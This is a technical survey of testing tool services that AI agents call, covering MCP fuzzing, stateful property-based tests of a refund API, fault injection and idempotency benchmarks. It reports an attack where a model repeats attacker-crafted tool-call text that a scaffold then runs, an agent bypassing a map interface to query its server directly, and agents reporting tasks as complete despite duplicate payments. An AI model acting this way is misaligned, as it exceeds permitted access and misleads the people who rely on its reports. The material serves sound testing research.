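An MCP tool's schema often specifies only that an argument is a string, which gives a fuzzer little guidance. The tool's description is usually more detailed because the model relies on it. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) uses the description to choose the tests. If an argument is described as a file inside the workspace, the fuzzer tries paths that lead outside it, such as `../../etc/passwd`. The fuzzer uses a language model to help match arguments with a library of 74 security checks and write the first inputs, but not to judge the results.

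The checks matter because a tool can read a forbidden file without crashing or returning an error. Where ToFu can run the tool's code itself, it records the files, processes and network addresses the tool touches. Where it can't, it reports a fault when the tool accepts an input it should have refused. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 open-source servers with 3,405 tools and verified faults in 343 tools across 118 servers.

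Servers already on the public internet have similar problems. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched 11 sources for them in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414. Thirteen of the scanner's 34 test modules inspected what a server published about itself, and the other 21 sent it requests. The modules covered such things as injected commands, malformed protocol messages and tools that change their descriptions during a session. Padilla left out denial-of-service tests to avoid disrupting other people's servers.

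Padilla checked the strongest signals by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers. In one server, a document search passed its query straight to the database, so a crafted query returned far more than it should. The automatic signals were much more common, with 38 servers showing signs of command injection and 52 accepting malformed messages. These counts are estimates, because Padilla worked alone and had not yet measured how often each module raises false alarms.

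Of the servers tested, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all were open. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run system commands without requiring any login. The sample excludes servers that run only on a user's own machine, and 41.6% of the servers found on July 21 were gone three days later. It is better evidence about careless deployments than about well-run companies' servers.

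### Requests that no real client would send

A fuzzer can produce thousands of failures overnight, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* describes how one team does this for open-source code libraries. The team replays each crash several times and drops it if it doesn't recur in the same place. It then tries to cause the crash through the library's own command-line program, or through a short program that uses only public functions. If neither works, the team drops the crash, reasoning that no real caller would put the library in that state. It also drops crashes that the library's documentation makes the caller's responsibility. For example, FlatBuffers, a library for storing data, tells callers to verify untrusted data before reading it, so a crash on unverified data doesn't count.

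Developers no longer know what mix of callers their interface has, so they can't safely dismiss a fuzzing failure because "no real client would send that." Dismissing it is reasonable when the caller is a program whose author can read the documentation. Agents, however, invent arguments, and one may read that it must call `list_charges` before `refund` and then skip the step. Claude Mythos 5 bypassed a government map's interface and queried the server behind it. Replaying failures is just as useful for a service.

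An attacker can even choose the exact arguments. Ananto and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker asks a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. The model repeats it, and the scaffold executes the call. They reproduced this with six common scaffolds, including LangGraph and AutoGen. They conclude that testers should treat any argument the schema allows as possibly hostile, even if they haven't shown how an attacker would get a model to send it. If a service accepts requests over a network, testers should also send requests the schema forbids, since the service can't rely on every scaffold to check them.

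The developer should therefore ask whether anyone with valid credentials could get the request to the service, not whether a sensible client would send it. The developer should still dismiss some failures, such as those the harness caused by editing the database directly or calling an internal function that no outside request can reach.

Testers can rank the rest by their effects. If a refund of −€100 causes a server error and changes nothing, the fault is minor. If the same error appears after the money has moved, it is urgent, because a retry could pay twice.

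### Valid calls that do harm

Fuzzing works best on requests that are individually invalid. Suppose the refund code compares each refund with the original charge but ignores earlier refunds. Two refunds of €30 on a €50 charge will then both succeed. Both requests are valid and both replies look normal, so the fuzzer's built-in checks find nothing. The developer's ledger check would catch the fault if the fuzzer happened to send both refunds, but nothing guides it to do so. The second refund returns the same status code as the first and runs the same lines of code, so step 6 of the loop doesn't count it as new. RESTler and EvoMaster build sequences of calls, but largely to obtain the identifiers that later calls need.

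Calls with the wrong meaning are even harder to catch. Suppose `create_charge` takes an amount in euros and an agent treats it as cents. For a €20 order, it sends 2000, and the customer pays a hundred times too much. A fuzzer may well send 2000 too, but it has no order to compare the amount with, so more fuzzing won't expose the mistake. The developer can make the mistake less likely by naming the argument `amount_in_euros`, but testing whether that works requires an agent with a task to carry out.

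## Testing sequences of calls against stated properties

A fuzzer would find the two excessive refunds only by luck. *Property-based testing* can produce such sequences often. The developer states a property that must always hold and describes how to generate calls. A tool then runs many random sequences, checks the property as it goes, and reduces any failing sequence to its shortest form.

### From QuickCheck to sequences of calls

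*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method for the programming language Haskell. A test needs a *generator*, which produces random inputs, and a *property*, a function that returns true or false for each input. For example, a property might check that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. QuickCheck tests this property on 100 random lists and reports any list that fails.

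Random testing works best when the test inputs are distributed like real ones. Claessen and Hughes pointed out that this is impossible for reusable code, because nobody knows how later programs will use it, so they let the tester set the distribution. The developer of a service for AI agents also doesn't know how agents will use it.

Randomly generated inputs that fail a test usually contain details irrelevant to the failure. Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, added a step, now called *shrinking*, that searches for a smaller input that still fails. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) demonstrates shrinking with the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. Whichever counterexample it finds first, QuickCheck almost always reports [0, 1], which is about the simplest one.

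Whether a refund should succeed depends on earlier calls, so testing one input at a time isn't enough. The *stateful* form of the method generates whole sequences of calls. It first appeared in a commercial version of QuickCheck for the language Erlang, according to the documentation of quickcheck-state-machine, a Haskell library. The developer writes a *state model*, a small program (not a language model) that tracks what the service's state should be. The developer specifies when each type of call is allowed, how it changes the state model, and what the service should reply. The tool makes each call on the real service and compares the result with the state model's prediction.

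A state model can ignore storage, speed and networks, so it can be far smaller than the service. Hughes's *How I found 5 race conditions* specifies dets, Erlang's table store, in fewer than 100 lines of code, while dets itself has more than 6,000.

### Finding a double refund

The faulty `refund` tool compares each refund only with the original charge, so a caller can break the refund limit by charging €100 and refunding €60 twice. The pseudocode below tests for this, using the format described in *Stateful tests*, part of the documentation for Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. *Rules* are the calls Hypothesis can choose from, and an *invariant* is a check that runs after every call.

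```
start of each run:
    open a new account with an empty ledger
    model = {}              # charge ID -> amount, refunded
    returned_ids = []

rule create(amount from 1 to 200):
    id = service.create_charge(new order, customer, amount)
    model[id] = (amount, refunded = 0)
    add id to returned_ids

rule refund(id from returned_ids, amount from 1 to 200):
    left_on_charge = model[id].amount - model[id].refunded
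    left_under_cap = 1000 - total refunded in model
    expected = amount <= left_on_charge
               and amount <= left_under_cap
    reply = service.refund(id, amount)
    if expected: model[id].refunded += amount
    assert reply.accepted == expected

invariant:
    for each id in model:
        assert ledger.refunded(id) <= model[id].amount
```

A run takes seconds, so the daily cap of €1,000 applies to the run as a whole. The pseudocode leaves out the rules for `list_charges` and `send_receipt`. By default, Hypothesis would try 100 sequences of up to 50 calls each. One of them might go like this:

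```
1. create_charge €35     -> A
2. create_charge €100    -> B
3. refund A €20          -> accepted
4. list_charges          -> A, B
5. refund B €60          -> accepted
6. refund A €40          -> refused
7. create_charge €12     -> C
8. send_receipt B        -> sent
9. refund B €60          -> accepted   (the test fails)
```

The tool now shrinks the sequence. The failure recurs without steps 4, 7 and 8, so they go. Step 1 can't go on its own, because steps 3 and 6 use charge A. As *Exploring API Behaviours Through Generated Examples* (2023) notes, a shrinker must not remove values that other calls refer to. It can remove all three together, however. If it removes step 5, the failure disappears, so step 5 stays. That leaves three calls:

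```
create_charge €100 -> B
refund B €60
refund B €60
```

Most tools shrink numbers too, so the developer would probably see a charge of €1 with two refunds of €1.

Each attempt to shrink a failing sequence calls the real service and changes its state. *QuickREST* (2019) warns that the shortened sequence may therefore not be the one that causes the error. Opening a new account for each attempt largely avoids this problem in the billing test.

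The test finds the fault only because the refund rule takes its charge IDs from `returned_ids`. If the rule used randomly generated IDs instead, the service would refuse nearly every refund, the state model would predict the refusal, and the test would pass however long it ran. Hughes illustrates the problem with the false claim that two random numbers are never equal. If the numbers come from the full range of 64-bit integers, QuickCheck will in practice never disprove the claim. About 3.3% of tests disprove it with QuickCheck's ordinary integer generator, and 9.3% do with a generator that favors smaller numbers.

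Reusing IDs doesn't help much if there are too many to choose from. Two random refunds hit the same charge only one time in 20 when the pool has 20 charges, compared with one time in three when it has three.

### Choosing what to generate

**Sequence length.** The double refund takes three calls, but some faults need more. *Qcheck in industry* (2013) describes a phone conference system that wrongly treated a call as full only after the tester added two callers, removed one, then added and removed a caller twice more. A tool that picks evenly between two operations has a 1 in 128 chance of producing that exact order in seven steps. With four operations, the chance is 1 in 16,384. Long runs help because each contains many short sequences, and shrinking makes the failures readable again. In the billing test, however, the service refuses every refund once a run reaches the €1,000 cap, so continuing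 the run much longer would reveal little more about refunds.

**Weights.** If all four tools are equally likely, half the calls will be `list_charges` and `send_receipt`, which move no money. QuickCheck and similar libraries let the developer make refunds more frequent. Two refunds of one charge expose the fault about one time in six if the charge and both refunds are independent random amounts up to €200, and about half the time if each refund is a random amount up to the size of the charge. The generator should still include some refunds larger than the charge, because the service has to refuse those too.

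Another technique, *swarm testing*, randomly leaves some operations out of each run, so some runs consist almost entirely of charges and refunds. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (2021), which describes the fuzzer Schemathesis, credits Hypothesis's heuristics, including swarm testing, with much of the fuzzer's performance.

**Illegal calls.** Stateful tests often have *preconditions*, which stop the testing tool from making calls that the caller is not supposed to make. For example, the tests of a circular buffer in Hughes's *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane* never read from the buffer while it is empty. That is reasonable for a library whose users are expected to follow its rules. But if the billing test had a precondition that each refund must fit the remaining balance, it would never send the second €60 refund and would miss the fault it is meant to find.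 A service that agents call needs tests that make illegal calls and check that the service refuses them.

Discarding calls after the server refuses them causes the opposite problem. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the PostgreSQL database that drops every query the server rejects, so the test can't detect when the server rejects valid queries. The billing test can detect wrongly refused calls because it checks both acceptances and refusals against the state model.

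**Concurrent callers.** Suppose the developer corrects the check so that `refund` looks up the remaining balance and pays only if it covers the request. If two agents each request €60 at the same moment, both requests may read a balance of €100 before either payment is recorded, and `refund` would then pay €120 in total. Tests that make one call at a time can't find this bug.

The same state model can be used to detect interference between parallel calls. The tool runs a few calls in order, then two short sequences in parallel. It then checks whether making the calls one at a time, in some order, would have produced the same replies. For the two refunds, either order gives one acceptance and one refusal, so two acceptances prove that the calls interfered. In his tests of dets, Hughes first validated the state model with sequential tests and then ran parallel ones. In the first fault he shows,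 two insertions ran at once and one returned "ok", although the documentation promises true or false.

The parallel part has to be short, because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Two callers making five calls each can interleave in 252 ways, and three callers in 756,756. Whether the fault appears also depends on timing, so the tool should repeat each sequence several times, especially while shrinking.

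**Recorded agent traces.** Real agents may combine calls in ways that a random generator seldom does. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) record agents' steps with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logging what software does. They use the recordings to test the agents, but a service's developer could use such recordings as starting points for test sequences. The harness would replace each recorded charge ID with a reference to the call that returned it, replay the session on a test account, then try variations such as repeating or omitting a call. Recordings cover only past callers, so they should be used alongside random sequences.

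### Measuring coverage of state transitions

Line coverage doesn't distinguish a second refund from a first. A better measure for sequences uses a list of the states a charge can be in. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) defines *state coverage* as complete when the tests have reached every state. *Transition coverage* also requires the tests to try every kind of call in every state. The table shows what should happen to refunds that stay under the daily cap.

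| State of the charge | Refund within the remaining balance | Refund above the balance, but not above the charge | Refund above the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not refunded | Accept | Impossible | Refuse |
| Partly refunded | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fully refunded | Impossible | Refuse | Refuse |

Seven of the nine combinations are possible. The faulty service handles five correctly and wrongly accepts the refund in the other two, which are in the middle column. If the harness counts how often each combination occurs, the developer can see from a zero in that column that the test has not yet checked for a double refund.

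The measure depends on how the developer groups the states and calls. If the table treated all refunds up to the size of the charge as one kind, a small second refund could mark the entry for partly refunded charges as tested without exposing the fault. Even a full table covers only single steps. Showing that a property holds over all possible sequences requires a proof.

### Tests written by agents

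Writing good properties takes time, and language models can do some of the work. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 test 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read each module, looked for properties claimed in the code or its documentation, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the code or the test was at fault and revised the test if necessary.

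The agent produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 50 from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample left out the lowest-scoring reports, the rate for all 984 may be lower. Under a stricter scoring system, 21 reports received the top score, and 18 of those were valid. The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug.

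One of the bugs was in a function meant to split a dictionary into chunks, which kept returning the first chunk. Testing the property that the chunks should add up to the original exposed it. In a typical false alarm, the agent tested whether a class behaved like a dictionary. The class is built on Python's dictionary type and has "dict" in its name, but its maintainer never meant it to behave like one. A billing agent could make the same kind of mistake by assuming, for example, that an order can be charged again after a full refund.

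Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109 of them, including 65 that nobody else had reported, and rejected three. The rest are still pending. A model first discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered failures, only nine were real bugs. A developer who lets an agent write tests can therefore expect to have to sort real bugs from false alarms.

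Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed them. In one case, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the timing rules in the manual for cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs. Comparing the model with cronie showed that cronie listed an extra Monday run for a job set for every second day from Sunday. This approach is similar to the billing test's, but it checks one schedule at a time instead of a sequence of calls.

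### Agents that write generators and infer rules

An agent can also write just the generator. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) compared generators written by coding agents with generators written by people on seven Java programs. The agents' generators reached more branches of the code on six programs, and the difference was statistically significant on four. One program was a compiler with code that runs only if a class inherits from another and redefines one of its methods. Random programs seldom contain such classes, but a generator can produce them deliberately, just as a billing generator can refund a charge twice.

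STITCH, a tool for libraries written in C and C++, goes further by inferring which sequences of calls are legal. Green, Brown and Le Goues (2026), in *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads the library's public interface and writes a small block of code for each function. The block states what the function needs and what it produces.
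2. The blocks attach notes to the objects they handle, such as whether a file is open. A block that needs an open file checks the note and stops the run if the file is closed.
3. A fuzzer joins blocks into sequences, keeping those that reach new code.
4. When a sequence crashes, an agent judges whether the library is at fault or the sequence misused it. In the second case, another agent corrects the blocks.

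One crash required six particular calls in order, from a set of 81 functions. Picking functions at random would produce that order about once in 282 billion tries. A hand-written fuzzing program already existed for that part of the library, but in three years of use it had never called the functions involved.

Green and colleagues tried STITCH on 1,365 open-source projects, and it set up 915 of them. It found 3,371 distinct crashes but classified 2,427 of them as misuse. The researchers then reviewed 170 reports by hand and submitted 131 bugs in 102 projects. Maintainers have fixed 73 and rejected three.

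A service's developer should be slower to dismiss a failure as misuse. In libjpeg-turbo, an image library, STITCH combined an option with a function in a way that the documentation seemed to allow, and an attacker could have exploited the resulting crash. The maintainers classed this as misuse and clarified the documentation. Green and colleagues then found several other projects that used the library in the same way.

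STITCH would also miss the double refund, because it looks for crashes and the faulty service never crashes. Its object tracking would still be useful in a billing test if the test used the notes to predict which calls the service should refuse, instead of avoiding those calls.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A property can be true and still be too weak to catch a fault. For example, reversing a list twice should give back the original list, but a broken reverse function that returns every list unchanged also passes this test. Similarly, the faulty billing service satisfies the property that no single refund exceeds its charge.

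Hughes measured how much the choice of property matters by planting eight faults, one at a time, in code that stores data in a tree. Properties that only checked whether the tree was still well formed missed five of them. Comparing each operation with a simple model found all eight, after about six tests on average. Properties that described the result of a single call took 77 tests on average when they found a fault at all. The example is small and has no concurrent callers, so these figures are only a rough guide for a real service.

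Good properties can also pass because the inputs are too easy. Claessen and Hughes tested an algorithm that matches pairs of expressions, and every property passed. But they found that in over 95% of the relevant tests, one of the two expressions was just a variable, which matches almost anything. A better generator cut the share of trivial cases to between 20% and 25%.

The hardest problem to notice is a state model that repeats the service's mistake. If the developer copies the comparison from the refund code, the state model will also predict that the second €60 succeeds, and the test will find no mismatch on any call. An agent that reads the code to write the test may repeat the mistake too. So will a tool that learns the state model by observing the service, as in *Automated Test-Case Generation for REST APIs Using Model Inference Search Heuristic* (2024). Such a tool can discover useful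 sequences, but it doesn't learn what the service should do.

The invariant in the pseudocode would still catch the copied mistake, because it compares the refunds in the ledger with the amount of the charge. An invariant that compared the ledger with the state model's total would miss it, since both would be €120.

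## Injecting faults to test retries and duplicate actions

The tests so far assume that every call gets a reply, but on a real network some replies never arrive. Suppose an agent asks the billing service to refund €20 of a €50 charge and gets a timeout after 30 seconds. The agent can't tell which of these happened:

- The request never reached the service, so the customer has no refund.
- The service paid the €20, but its reply disappeared on the way back.
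- The request is stuck in a queue, and the service will pay in another minute.

If the agent sends the refund again, the customer gets the right amount in the first case and €40 in the other two. If the agent gives up, the customer gets nothing in the first case.

According to AWS's guide *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once (send it and never repeat it) or at least once (repeat it until a confirmation arrives), but harder to perform it exactly once. An AWS workflow library lets developers choose between the two simpler options for each step. Its documentation recommends "at most once" for charging a card, which prevents double charges but means that some charges never happen.

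Databases have the same problem. FoundationDB's *Automatic Idempotency* describes a transaction that adds one to a counter. If the caller can't tell whether the transaction committed, the usual retry loop runs it again, and the counter may go up by two.

The five billing properties would not catch the duplicated refund, because €40 is less than the €50 charge and well under the daily cap. Order numbers prevent duplicate charges through `create_charge`, since the service allows only one charge per order. But a shop may have good reason to refund €20 twice, so the service needs a way to tell a repeated request from a second intended refund. The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller creates for one intended action and sends with every attempt. The developer can then add a sixth property, that the service commits at most one refund for each account and key.

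### Simulating the failures

To test this, the developer has to cause each failure on purpose and know what really happened. A simulated service for this purpose has four parts:

1. Seeded state. A number called the seed determines the starting records and every random delay, so the same seed recreates the same conditions.
2. A virtual clock. Time passes only when the test advances it, so a two-hour delay can be over in an instant.
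3. Faults at the boundary. The harness drops, delays or repeats messages as they enter or leave the service.
4. An effect ledger, which shows how many refunds the service really paid.

A run in which the request gets stuck might go like this:

```
seed 17: one €50 charge, no refunds
00:00  refund €20 sent         (fault: hold for 90 seconds)
00:30  caller gets a timeout
00:35  list_charges            -> no refund yet
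00:40  refund €20 sent again   -> accepted
01:30  the first refund executes
end    ledger: two refunds of €20   (the test fails)
```

A short script can act as the caller in these tests. If the caller is an agent, reusing the seed reproduces the service's behavior but not the agent's choices, so the harness should record the agent's calls and replay them.

The method comes from *deterministic simulation testing* of distributed systems, which run on many machines. The engineers behind FoundationDB, a database that Apple and Snowflake use, built a simulator before the database itself. The paper *FoundationDB* explains that the simulator runs the real database code on simulated machines inside one process, and also simulates the network, disks, clock and random numbers. Nothing outside the simulation can vary, so the engineers can reproduce any failure exactly. They run tens of thousands of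 simulations every night, according to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*.

Two of their techniques would suit the billing service. The simulator can add a delay or return an unnecessary error at many points in the code. The billing developer could do this between paying the customer and saving the refund, where a failure does the most harm. The engineers also count how many runs reach a rare condition, such as a full buffer, and add more faults if the count is too low.

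### Twelve ways to fail

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, by Jiapeng Li of Microsoft, studies whether the model, the scaffold or the service should prevent duplicates. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Some have realistic limitations. Searches may take two minutes to show a new record, and one social platform offers no way to list posts. Of the 11 kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat, only two accept an idempotency key.

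LIMBO injects 12 kinds of fault:

| What the agent sees | What happened | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Not executed | Check, then send again |
| Timeout | Executed, reply lost | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout | Executes 90 seconds after sending | Resend with the same key, or wait and ask a human |
| Timeout | Executes 40 seconds to two hours after sending | Resend with the same key |
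| Server error (500) | Not executed | Check, then send again |
| Server error (500) | Executed | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout on a batch | First half executed | Check, then send the missing part |
| Success | Executed twice | Send a key with the first request |
| "Retry later" (503) | Not executed | Retry |
| Rate limit (429) | Not executed | Wait, then retry |
| Lasting outage (503) | Not executed | Stop and report |
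| Renamed field (400) | Not executed | Correct the arguments |

Li tested nine models from five companies in a minimal scaffold, and some of them also in three production scaffolds (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Over 25,930 episodes, the agents carried out tasks such as charging several customers and notifying the finance department. They could also wait, or ask a simulated human operator who knew what had really happened.

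When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked whether the write had gone through before sending it again, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes. After a misleading server error, they duplicated it in 8%. Two weaker models duplicated writes in 18% and 47% of such episodes.

When the request was still on its way, the same six models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing and sent it again, as in the run above. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a read with a known lag, and they waited out that lag, counting from the error. But the lag starts when the request takes effect, and the agents had no way of knowing when that was.

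When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate across the six models was 74%. The agent saw an ordinary success, so it had no reason to check for a duplicate. It could have prevented one only by sending an idempotency key with the request.

Being able to check the result could even lead to more duplicates. Excluding double delivery, these models duplicated 28% of unsafe writes when they could read the result immediately, but only 13% when they couldn't read it at all. Without a way to check, agents usually asked the operator, who always gave the right answer, though a real operator might not.

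Agents seldom reported the duplicates. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A developer who relies on callers to report duplicates will therefore miss most of them.

### Why checking first can't always work

Li proved that no amount of checking solves the problem of a delayed request. Suppose a refund request sent without a key times out at time 0. In world A the request is lost for good, while in world B the service executes it at time δ. Reads lag by λ seconds. The agent follows a rule that depends only on what it sees and that, in world A, always completes the refund within T seconds.

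1. In world A, only a second request can complete the refund, so the agent sends one by time T.
2. Suppose the delay δ in world B is longer than T + λ. Until the first request executes, every read in world B gives the same answer as in world A.
3. The agent has therefore seen the same things in both worlds when it decides to resend, so it resends in world B too.
4. At time δ, the first request executes as well, and the customer gets two refunds.

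For example, an agent that always resends within five minutes will pay twice if the first request takes ten minutes and reads have no lag. An agent that never resends is safe in world B but leaves the customer without a refund in world A. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent decides, so it applies to smarter models too.

If the delay has a known limit, so that every request either executes within Δ seconds or never does, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds, check, and then decide safely. The billing developer could create such a limit by giving each request an expiry time and refusing it afterwards.

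Li tested a wrapper that waits before checking. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced the right result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced the right result in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

Idempotency keys avoid the wait. Li's second proof assumes that the service executes a request with a given key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and can resume an interrupted batch. The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation.

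1. The first request, any copies the network makes and every retry carry the same key, so the service executes at most one of them.
2. The agent continues until the service confirms the refund, so the service executes at least one.

The service therefore pays exactly once. In world B, the delayed request arrives, its key has already been used, and nothing happens.

### Changing the service instead of the caller

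In another experiment, Li let every unsafe write accept a key, documented the new argument in the tool descriptions, and changed nothing else. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% with delayed requests and from 74% to 7% with double delivery.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key the first time or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of episodes ended with every action done exactly once.

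Some failures therefore need a change to the service's *contract*, meaning what it promises about each call, because better callers can't prevent them. Li tested this limit with an artificial wrapper that knew about every request in transit, which no real caller could, and blocked any resend that would cause a duplicate. Without the extra keys, this wrapper still achieved only 87%. Nearly all its remaining duplicates came from double delivery of writes that accepted no key.

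The choice of scaffold hardly mattered. Agents duplicated 27–30% of writes in the three production scaffolds and 26% in the minimal one. The choice of model, which a service's developer can't control, mattered more. Even with delayed requests, the duplication rates of the six strongest models ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

The developer can also write better tool descriptions, though this helps less. When Li removed all statements about how quickly reads show new data, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write was unsafe to repeat didn't reduce the duplicate rate. Li's tasks told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates of delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%, so the reported rates may understate how often agents duplicate actions under ordinary instructions.

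MCP leaves developers to make repeated calls safe. A server can label a tool as safe to repeat, but the label is only a hint. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The July 2026 version of the protocol also lets a server pause in the middle of an action, and the client resumes it by sending the request again. A billing service that uses this feature would have to handle repeated requests even if the network never failed.

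### Testing the keys themselves

A service that accepts idempotency keys can still handle them wrongly. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* shows how many behaviors a real API contract has to define. In the first version of its API, Stripe saves the reply to the first request and returns it for every repeat with the same key. Stripe refuses a repeat that has different parameters. It may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a repeat sent after deletion as a new request.

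The billing developer can test each of these rules with a scripted caller and the ledger:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Repeat with the same key and amount | One refund, and the same reply as before |
| Repeat with the same key but a different amount | One refund, then a refusal |
| Same key from two accounts, each refunding its own charge | Two refunds |
| Two copies at the same moment | One refund |
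| First request arrives after the retry | One refund |
| Crash after the payment but before the service saves it, then a retry | One refund |
| Repeat after the key expires | Whatever the documentation promises |

The crash is the hardest case because the billing service itself calls the card processor, and after restarting it can't determine whether the payment went through. It therefore has to save a key before requesting the payment and use the same key when it retries.

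Tests should also cover when keys expire, because providers differ. Chargebee, another billing company, recognizes repeats for only 30 minutes. LIMBO's slowest requests take up to two hours, so a service with that limit could treat a copy that slow as a new request. The service should store keys for longer than any request can stay in transit.

Saved errors can also mislead callers. Version 1 of Stripe's API replays even 500 errors, so an agent that correctly retries with the same key may keep getting the same error. It might then try a new key, which removes the protection against duplicate actions. In version 2, Stripe tries to finish the incomplete work and returns an updated reply.

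Agents can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out request with its valid key, and sometimes a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when it saw no other key, in 39 when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", and in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly. The test had only four tasks, and the models answered without a reasoning step, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, a service has little to gain from showing callers keys that belong to other requests.

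Liu and colleagues also show why a tester shouldn't judge a retry by a single outcome. In 11 of the 40 decisions with the "recovery key", the model retried with the useless key. That retry works if the original request failed, but causes a second payment if the request succeeded or is still on its way. They therefore replayed every decision in all three situations. Testers of real agents can similarly run each fault in pairs that look identical to the agent but differ in what happened to the original request.

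### Wrappers that check before retrying

Many callers use software that handles retries for the model. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that works like this:

1. Send the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the result is unclear, wait and then check whether the intended change has happened.
3. If it has, report success. If it hasn't, resend with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, wait and check again.

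The experiment used a small Gemini model on two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. But the comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, which exaggerates the benefit over an ordinary agent. In a separate test, a wrapper that checked and never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper.

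Li found that a similar wrapper hardly helped strong models, which already check for themselves. A more elaborate version told the model that the wrapper would check before any repeat. With that version, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator less often and resent requests more often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Software that retries without checking did the most damage. Many client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the model sees the error. When Li added this behavior, the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A developer who publishes a client library for the billing service should therefore make it attach keys before it retries.

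### What a simulation leaves out

LIMBO's services are simulated, so its results show how agents respond to a type of contract, but not whether a particular billing service meets its contract. To test that, the developer has to run the real billing code and simulate only what surrounds it.

Even then, the simulated parts may behave better than the real ones. Several bugs got past FoundationDB's simulator because the operating system guaranteed less than the engineers had believed, according to *FoundationDB*. Similarly, a stand-in card processor that stores keys forever would hide what happens when the real one deletes them. FoundationDB's simulator also can't test code from outside suppliers or reliably detect performance problems. When the engineers find a bug in real use, they almost always improve the simulator until it reproduces the bug before they start debugging.

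The virtual clock is also an assumption. *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation* (2026) treats the way a simulator represents time as part of the testing model. For example, if the billing simulator advances the clock only between calls, a key can never expire halfway through a refund. LIMBO's delays are invented, so its success rates for waiting would differ on a network with shorter delays, but the proof about checking doesn't depend on the delays.

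### Misreading the results

An agent decides what to look at and when, which also complicates fault-injection tests. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,191 runs of simulated shop and airline tasks with five models. In one of its four faults, the airline's service reported changing a reservation that it had left unchanged. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation again.

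The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen the unchanged reservation, which was evidence that the call had failed, in only 17 of those runs. In another 27, they saw it only after first using the report, for instance after telling the customer that the flight had changed. In the remaining 57, they never saw it. The 101 runs therefore don't show that agents usually ignore evidence that a call has failed.

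The models also differed in whether they checked the reservation again. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs without rereading the reservation, so those runs don't show how it would have responded to seeing that nothing had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in only one.

Small changes to the interface can affect whether agents see evidence of an error in time. Agents saw it in 54 of 115 runs when there was a cue to read the reservation again. When He and colleagues removed the cue, agents never saw the evidence in time and relied on the false report in all 115 runs. Agents can also accept an error when the evidence against it is in the same reply. In another fault, the service returned a flight home dated before the outbound flight, and the agents accepted the wrong date in all 149 runs.

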